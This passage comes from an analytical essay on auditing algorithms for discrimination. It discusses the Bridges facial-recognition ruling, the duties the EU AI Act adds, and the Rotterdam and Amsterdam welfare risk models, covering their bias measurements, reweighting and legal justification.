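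Le Merrer and colleagues expect courts to give surrogates little weight, but the shifting burden of proof is a reason to be less pessimistic. A European claimant has to raise a presumption of discrimination, and a surrogate with high fidelity for both groups might do that even if it could not prove the case. If the company replied that the postcode penalty existed only in the surrogate, it would have to support this with evidence about its own system, which it is well placed to produce. A court might still reject the surrogate at the outset, particularly if the estimated gap was so small that the surrogate's errors could explain it.

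### Bridges: a police force that could not check its software

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 also requires public bodies in Britain to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, even before anyone proves a disparity. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales applied this duty to facial recognition in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). South Wales Police had used cameras in Cardiff to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges argued, among other things, that the force had never properly considered whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

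He did not allege that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. The lower court had rejected his argument largely for that reason. The Court of Appeal held that this reasoning put "the cart before the horse", because the duty is meant to make authorities look for problems they do not yet know about. Authorities that lack the necessary information must take reasonable steps to get it.

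The force had some statistics. A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts from deployments in 2017 and 2018 and saw no bias.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 188 | 102 |
| Correct | 64 | 18 |
| False | 124 | 84 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 66% | 82% |

The difference between 66% and 82% gives a z of about 3.0, so the figures hardly support his conclusion about sex. They do not prove bias either, because the z-test assumes that the alerts are independent, and many of the false alerts for women involved the same two watchlist faces, whose features were so generic that the software kept matching them.

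The court identified a more basic flaw, which was that the officer knew who had triggered an alert but not who had walked past without triggering one, because the system deleted those images almost immediately. If the cameras had scanned 50,000 men and 50,000 women, the false alert rates would have been 0.25% for men and 0.17% for women. With 80,000 men and 20,000 women, they would have been 0.16% and 0.42%. The same 290 alerts could therefore have come from software that wrongly flagged men more often or women much more often. Deleting the images protected people's privacy but made the disparity impossible to measure from ordinary use.

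The manufacturer, NEC, would not release details of its training data because they were commercially sensitive. One of its managers testified that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that the force could not confirm this without more information. The court did not decide between them. It accepted that NEC's secrecy "may be understandable", but held that it did not relieve the police of their duty, which they could not delegate. The court also found that having officers check each match was not enough, partly because people make mistakes when they identify faces too.

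The evidence in the case focused on the training data, but balanced data do not guarantee equal accuracy. A more direct test is to run the software on many faces of known identity, sex and ethnicity and count the errors. This requires no access to the model's contents. The National Physical Laboratory, a British government institute, ran such a test for the London and South Wales police in 2023. It found no significant difference by sex or ethnicity at a match threshold of 0.6, but more false matches for black people at lower thresholds.

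The court in *Bridges* declared that the force had broken the law but did not order NEC to disclose anything. An authority that wants to comply therefore has to negotiate access before it buys a system, for example by writing a right to test it into the contract. The British duty is stricter than the written warning that Wisconsin requires for COMPAS scores, but it binds public authorities and would not apply to a private credit agency.

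### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will also require private companies to do some of this checking. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or decide on public benefits. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They will now apply to hiring, credit and benefits systems from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

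Developers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They will also have to keep technical documentation, which under Article 11 and an annex to the Act must cover the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimize, and its accuracy for particular groups. Documenting what the system is designed to optimize could be especially valuable, given how much the choice of target mattered in the IRS study.

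Article 77 gives access to the file to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, but not to the public or rejected applicants. Since the amendment, these bodies send their requests to the market surveillance authority, the regulator responsible for the Act, which must obtain the documents from the company if necessary. If the documents do not settle whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask the regulator to organize technical testing of the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 77*. This testing could provide the kind of query access that the plaintiffs in *Mobley* lack, but confidentiality rules may prevent the equality body from sharing the results with the person who complained.

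Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It can apply even when a human makes the final choice, so it may help people whose cases fall outside the *SCHUFA* ruling. The amendment did not postpone this article, but the right covers only high-risk systems. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so people will probably have little use for the right before then.

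The high-risk duties will not cover systems already in use when they take effect in December 2027, unless a system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply, but a private lender could keep using an old scoring model indefinitely without meeting the duties. This gives companies a reason to launch systems before December 2027 and to avoid redesigning them afterwards, even if a redesign would reduce a disparity.

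### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions, even though an auditor may need such data to compare groups. Sex and age are not on this list, so companies can test for disparities by sex or age under the ordinary data-protection rules. Estimating ethnic origin from names and addresses, as American auditors do, probably does not avoid the prohibition, because the CJEU held in 2022 that it also covers data that reveal a sensitive characteristic indirectly.

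The original Act allowed only developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for bias testing. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, extends this exception to organizations that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI. It has applied since 27 July 2026, so a bank can start testing its credit model for ethnic disparities before the high-risk duties begin.

An organization may use sensitive data under the exception only if it cannot test for bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Mondaq reports that the EU's two data-protection bodies had advised limiting the exception to cases where the risk from bias is serious enough. The final text requires that the possible bias be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental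 rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article expressly creates no duty for organizations covered only by the wider permission to test for bias. They can choose not to look for disparities, though they may then find it harder to rebut a presumption of discrimination.

The European Parliament and Council also require that no "other parties" receive or access the sensitive data, which makes outside audits harder. On a strict reading, a bank could not give its customers' ethnic data to a university team, as pymetrics did with data on its applicants' race. The team could instead write the analysis code and have the bank run it and return only totals, such as the number of approvals and refusals in each group. Those totals are enough to calculate selection rates, impact ratios and z-scores. The team would have to trust that the bank had run the code on the right records, or ask a regulator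 to check.

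## Amsterdam and Rotterdam: an interpretable and an opaque welfare model

Journalists at the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports have already tried an audit in which the holder of sensitive data runs an outsider's code and returns only totals. They used it on Smart Check, an interpretable model that Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. None of the model's inputs named a protected characteristic, but it still made more mistakes about some groups than others. The journalists had earlier examined a model from Rotterdam whose inputs included sex, age and command of Dutch, and they learned a great deal about it even though it was opaque.

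| | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | Everyone already on welfare | New applicants |
| Use | 2017 to 2021 | A pilot in 2023 |
| Inputs | 315, including sex and age | 15, none a protected characteristic |
| Model | 500 decision trees | A sum of curves |
| What the journalists held | Code, model file, training data without outcomes | Code and several versions of the model |
| Outcomes by group | None | Totals calculated by the city |

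### Rotterdam's 500 trees

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. Between 2017 and 2021 it ranked them by risk score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some only had to produce documents such as bank statements. Others received home visits, during which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. The model was meant to detect any breach of the rules, including innocent mistakes.

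The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 decision trees. Each tree assigns a person a value based on the answers to up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman. Each tree also corrects errors left by the ones before it, and the risk score is calculated from the sum of their values. A single tree is easy to follow, but one input may appear in hundreds of trees and have a different effect each time. About 20 of the inputs concerned language. Others recorded caseworkers' opinions, including comments on people's appearance.

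The journalists spent nearly two years obtaining the materials. Rotterdam released the source code, the list of inputs and, after months of negotiation, the model file. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent a web page of charts instead. The city had mistakenly included the real records, without names or postcodes, in the page's code. The journalists kept them for the analysis, relying on exemptions for journalism in data-protection law.

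Anyone who has the model file can query it without limit. *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a website based on the journalists' material, lets the public explore the model in real time.

### Changing one trait at a time

Lighthouse Reports ran two tests on the inputs. One compared real groups, for example by counting how many of the women and how many of the men in the training data scored in the top 10%. The other changed a single trait. The journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Some inputs had to change together because, for example, a person with no children cannot also have two children. The team found more than 130 rules linking inputs in this way.

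In the real data, women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's. When only sex changed, the gap grew to almost 0.02. The model therefore penalized women for their sex, while other differences between men and women offset part of the penalty in the real data. With everything else equal, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag a woman as a man.

Parenthood showed the opposite pattern. Real parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of everyone scored. When the journalists changed the data to give everyone one child and left everything else the same, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the disparity came from other traits that parents tend to have.

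The language inputs were the strongest proxies for ethnicity. When the journalists changed all these inputs from good Dutch to poor Dutch, the model became 2.2 times as likely to flag people. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent body that advises the government, had found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin.

The effects of individual inputs cannot just be added together, because trees combine inputs. Being a woman raised the average score by 0.022 for people without children and by 0.018 for parents. Nobody could test every combination of 315 inputs, so the journalists built a few profiles from interviews and their earlier results. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as it was to flag a single Dutch man.

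The trees did not show how few young people were in the training data. Only 52 people in the data, or 0.4%, were under 27, compared with about 7% of the city's welfare recipients. Age was nevertheless the most important input, and younger people scored higher.

The journalists did not have the outcomes, so they could not calculate how often the model was wrong about each group. If young people do break the rules more often, some of the difference in scores could be accurate. The training data also contained more high scores than the welfare population as a whole, so the exact ratios might differ in practice.

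Rotterdam's code included a script for checking whether certain groups were overrepresented among high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Other internal assessments found bias. The city changed the inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021, well before the journalists published their findings.

### How Smart Check calculated a score

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. The Smart Check model was meant to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and treat groups more equally than caseworkers had.

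Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, which has the same additive form as the surrogates that researchers fitted to COMPAS. Like Rotterdam's model, it consists of many small trees that correct one another's errors, but each tree normally uses only one input. Training goes through the inputs in turn, thousands of times, and makes a tiny correction at each step. The trees that use an applicant's assets then add up to one curve, which shows how much each level of assets raises or lowers the score. Developers can also allow some trees to use two inputs, which adds a term for that pair. The model adds these contributions to a starting point, and the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the total s into a risk score between 0 and 1. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

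The curves behind this invented example are simpler than the real ones:

| Input | Applicant's record | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | −0.20 |
| Previous benefits | Ended last year | +0.30 |
| Assets | €4,000 | +0.10 |
| Addresses on file | Three | +0.25 |
| Previous benefits and addresses together | | +0.05 |
| **Total** | | **+0.50** |

A total of 0.50 gives a risk score of 0.62, so the model flags her. If having a single address contributed −0.05 and made the paired term zero, her total would be 0.15 and her score 0.54, just below the threshold. The city could then tell her that she was flagged because of her addresses, and anyone with the curves could check this.

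Amsterdam's model used 15 inputs, including whether applicants had applied for or received benefits before, the sum of their assets and the number of addresses on file, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It dropped age after objections from its Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients.

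The training labels were a more serious problem. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, in which caseworkers' prejudices could have influenced who was investigated and what the investigators concluded. It admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. The IRS researchers avoided much of this problem by using random audits, but Amsterdam had no comparable sample.

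### Four ways to count the first model's mistakes

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the results for people with and without Dutch citizenship. In the table, TP means a correct flag, FP a mistaken flag, TN a correct decision not to flag, and FN a mistaken decision not to flag.

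| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive rate: of those who needed no investigation, the share flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate: of those flagged, the share flagged by mistake | FP / (TP + FP) | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| False positive share: of everyone in the group, the share flagged by mistake | FP / everyone | 17.7% | 13.7% |

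If not being flagged is the favourable outcome, the impact ratio for non-Dutch applicants is 0.470 / 0.654, or 0.72. Three of the four measures also show the model treating them worse. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, so flags on them were more often mistaken. ProPublica and the vendor of COMPAS had a similar disagreement for the same reason.

Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group that needed no investigation, which is 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones. By the reviewers' judgement, then, 60% and 47% did need one. Call this underlying rate p, and let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of these people whom the model flagged. The false positive rate (FPR) and false discovery rate (FDR) are then linked:

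FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

This follows from the definitions. Correct flags make up p × TPR of the group. Multiplying that share by FDR / (1 − FDR) gives the share flagged by mistake, and dividing the result by 1 − p gives the false positive rate. The rate is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Dutch applicants.

If two groups have the same false discovery rate and the same true positive rate but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ unless the model flags no one wrongly. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. A model could also equalize the false positive and false discovery rates, but with these values of p, its true positive rate would have to be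 about 1.7 times as high for Dutch applicants as for non-Dutch applicants.

Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. But if the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the false positive rate would be 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones, so a non-Dutch person whose application was in order would still be more likely to be flagged.

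All these measures depend on the reviewers' judgement. If a tenth of the "correct" flags on non-Dutch applicants were mistakes that the reviewers had endorsed, the false positive share for that group would be 21% instead of 18%.

### Reweighting the past

The first model failed the city's chosen test. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

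To correct the bias by nationality, the city reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others when the model learned. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones. Among the others, it did the reverse. One standard formula that produces this pattern is

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

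The numerator is how common a combination would be if nationality and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose there are 1,000 past cases:

| Nationality | Merited investigation | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western | Yes | 240 | 0.90 | 216 |
| Non-Western | No | 160 | 1.15 | 184 |
| Western | Yes | 300 | 1.08 | 324 |
| Western | No | 300 | 0.92 | 276 |

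Before weighting, 60% of the non-Western cases and 50% of the Western ones merited investigation. After weighting, the figure was 54% for both groups. An input that is useful only because it separates the two groups no longer helps predict the label, so its curve should flatten. The finished model does not need nationality as an input.

On the test data, reweighting nearly closed the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western nationals. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, because the city had not tried to correct for sex. Before reweighting, it had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened.

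Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular district. He argued that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The pilot and the end of Smart Check

The city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. Internal tests had suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but Lighthouse Reports found that in the pilot the number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that a flagged application needed one hardly changed. The bias had also reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

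The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to accept because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was nothing to compare it with directly.

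The city may be right about the bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, z would be 1.4, and chance could easily explain the difference. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, z would be 2.1, which is significant at the 5% level. In a pilot of that size, whether a relative difference of 22% is statistically significant depends on how often the model wrongly flagged people overall.

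If the reversal was real, its cause is unclear. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low, since the model had learned from data in which more than half the cases merited investigation. That would explain the excess of flags, which the city could have fixed by raising the threshold, but not why the errors shifted from one set of groups to another. The reweighting may have fitted past cases too closely, or the people who applied in 2023 may have been different from earlier applicants.

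Sources disagree about when the project ended. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot, according to openresearch.amsterdam and the Pulitzer Center. *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024), published in a Dutch law journal dated 15 March 2024, already described Smart Check as discontinued. The council agreed to the alderman's decision on 17 April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* places the decision in the autumn of 2024, which is almost certainly a mistake. The end date of September 2023 in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry probably marks the end of the pilot, not the decision to abandon the project.

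### An audit by remote control

Amsterdam gave the journalists its code, documentation and several versions of the model soon after they asked. Data-protection law barred the city from releasing individual applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote its own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned totals.

The totals were counts of correct and mistaken decisions for groups defined by sex, age, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship and parenthood. They covered the training and test data, the trial on past applications and the pilot, for the model before and after reweighting. These counts were enough to calculate every measure in the table above and to find the effect on parents, which the city had not looked for.

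The method requires trust in the city, which could have altered the numbers or run the code on the wrong records, and the journalists might not have noticed. They saw no sign of this, and their results largely matched the city's unpublished reports. An outsider can also check some of the results using only the totals. For example, the mistaken flags for men and women should add up to the same number as those for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, unless some records are incomplete. Such checks catch careless errors but not false numbers that were made to be consistent with each other.

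When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they supported the same conclusions. An agency could avoid these problems by saving the exact data, code and random seeds behind each published result.

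Totals also limit the audit to the questions someone thought to ask. Separate counts for women and for non-Dutch applicants cannot show how the model treated non-Dutch women, which was part of de Zwart's concern. An auditor with the individual records could follow up a surprising result immediately, whereas a remote auditor has to send the city another request for each new question.

### What reading the model added

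The Participation Council changed Smart Check before the pilot by objecting to specific inputs. This is a benefit of openness, but the members needed only a list of inputs and an explanation of their purpose. A city can publish such a list for an opaque model too. In Rotterdam, the municipal Court of Audit used the list of inputs to warn that including fluency in Dutch could lead to discrimination.

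In a model without paired terms, an input adds the same amount to the total for everyone with the same value, so a reader can learn its effect from one curve. The journalists who investigated Rotterdam's model had to rescore thousands of altered records to learn the average effect of each trait, and they could test only a few combinations. But they found the penalties for being a woman and for speaking poor Dutch. An auditor who has the model file can use queries to learn much of what an interpretable model would show.

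Interpretability matters more to applicants, who do not have the model file. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, gave non-binding advice on the Rotterdam case for the non-profit Algorithm Audit. They concluded that a city could not meaningfully explain a selection by hundreds of decision trees to the person selected. It could tell her only that some proportion of the trees had picked her because of her age and another because of her living arrangements. They recommended simpler methods, such as logistic regression, that let a city name the age range and living arrangement that led to the selection.

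Dutch administrative law also requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. But Meuwese and colleagues point out that using an algorithm does not itself count as a decision under the main statute, and that the general principles are too vague to determine which explanation is good enough.

None of this would have exposed the pilot's errors. The curves show how the model turns an application into a score, but not who will apply, which applications contain mistakes or how the two vary between groups. Although the city could read its model throughout, it needed the results of investigations to learn that the model wrongly flagged women more often. If the journalists had received outcomes for Rotterdam, they could have calculated the same kinds of error rates for its 500 trees as for Amsterdam's 15 curves.

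The city could have combined the two kinds of evidence by averaging each curve's contribution separately for female and male applicants. This would have shown which inputs accounted for the difference in scores. Rotterdam's model cannot be separated into the contributions of individual inputs as cleanly.

### Necessity and proportionality

Dutch law applies the European test of indirect discrimination. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) divides the test's necessity requirement into two parts. The benefit must be proportionate to the harm, and there must be no other means available that is less intrusive. Weerts stresses that fairness measures can inform this judgement but never replace it, because courts weigh the whole context and apply the test more or less strictly depending on the field and the characteristic.

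Rotterdam's model would probably fail a legal test for discrimination. It used sex as an input, and a protected characteristic may not normally be an explicit factor in decisions covered by the Dutch ban on discrimination. The city would also have to justify the indirect disadvantage caused by the language inputs. Its aim of paying people the right amount is legitimate, but the model was a poor way to achieve it. According to internal documents, the model was only 50% more accurate than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing".

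Random selection was also a realistic alternative, because Rotterdam already used it for some investigations. The city found a breach of the rules in about 21% of those cases. If "50% more accurate" refers to this rate, 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 breaches with the model and 210 with random selection. The city would have to argue that roughly 105 extra cases, some of them innocent mistakes, justified a system that was more than twice as likely to flag people with poor Dutch. It would also have to explain why it could not get similar results without the language inputs.

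Smart Check is a closer case. The first version put non-Dutch applicants at a clear disadvantage, but the city never used it to make decisions. In the pilot, which affected real applicants, the model was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. A claimant from either group would first have to establish a real disadvantage, and the 22% difference between women and men is not enough by itself to rule out chance. The model used fewer inputs, and they were more obviously connected to eligibility. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

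If the city did have to justify the model, it would struggle to show that the model was necessary. It had argued in the register that Smart Check was proportionate because it would spare people needless investigations, but the pilot did not support this claim. The Participation Council considered the project disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart advised the city in November 2023 that it had not shown enough need for the model to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Interpretability helps a city defend each of a model's inputs, but it does not show that the model works better than what it replaces.

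People can also disagree about an input they all understand. The Participation Council called the use of age discriminatory. El Aazani and colleagues rejected inputs such as postcode, sex, low literacy and number of children, but thought age acceptable under strict conditions.

The disparity continued after Amsterdam ended the project and returned to screening by caseworkers. The city had found that caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the groups that fared worse in the pilot. A court asking whether a less harmful alternative existed would have had to compare two imperfect screening methods.

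In a 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Gemeente Amsterdam proposed a trial that would add random checks to those that staff begin because something looks suspicious. El Aazani and colleagues had recommended continuous random samples for the same purpose. Random checks would show how often each group's claims contain mistakes when nobody has singled them out. Neither city's training data could show this.
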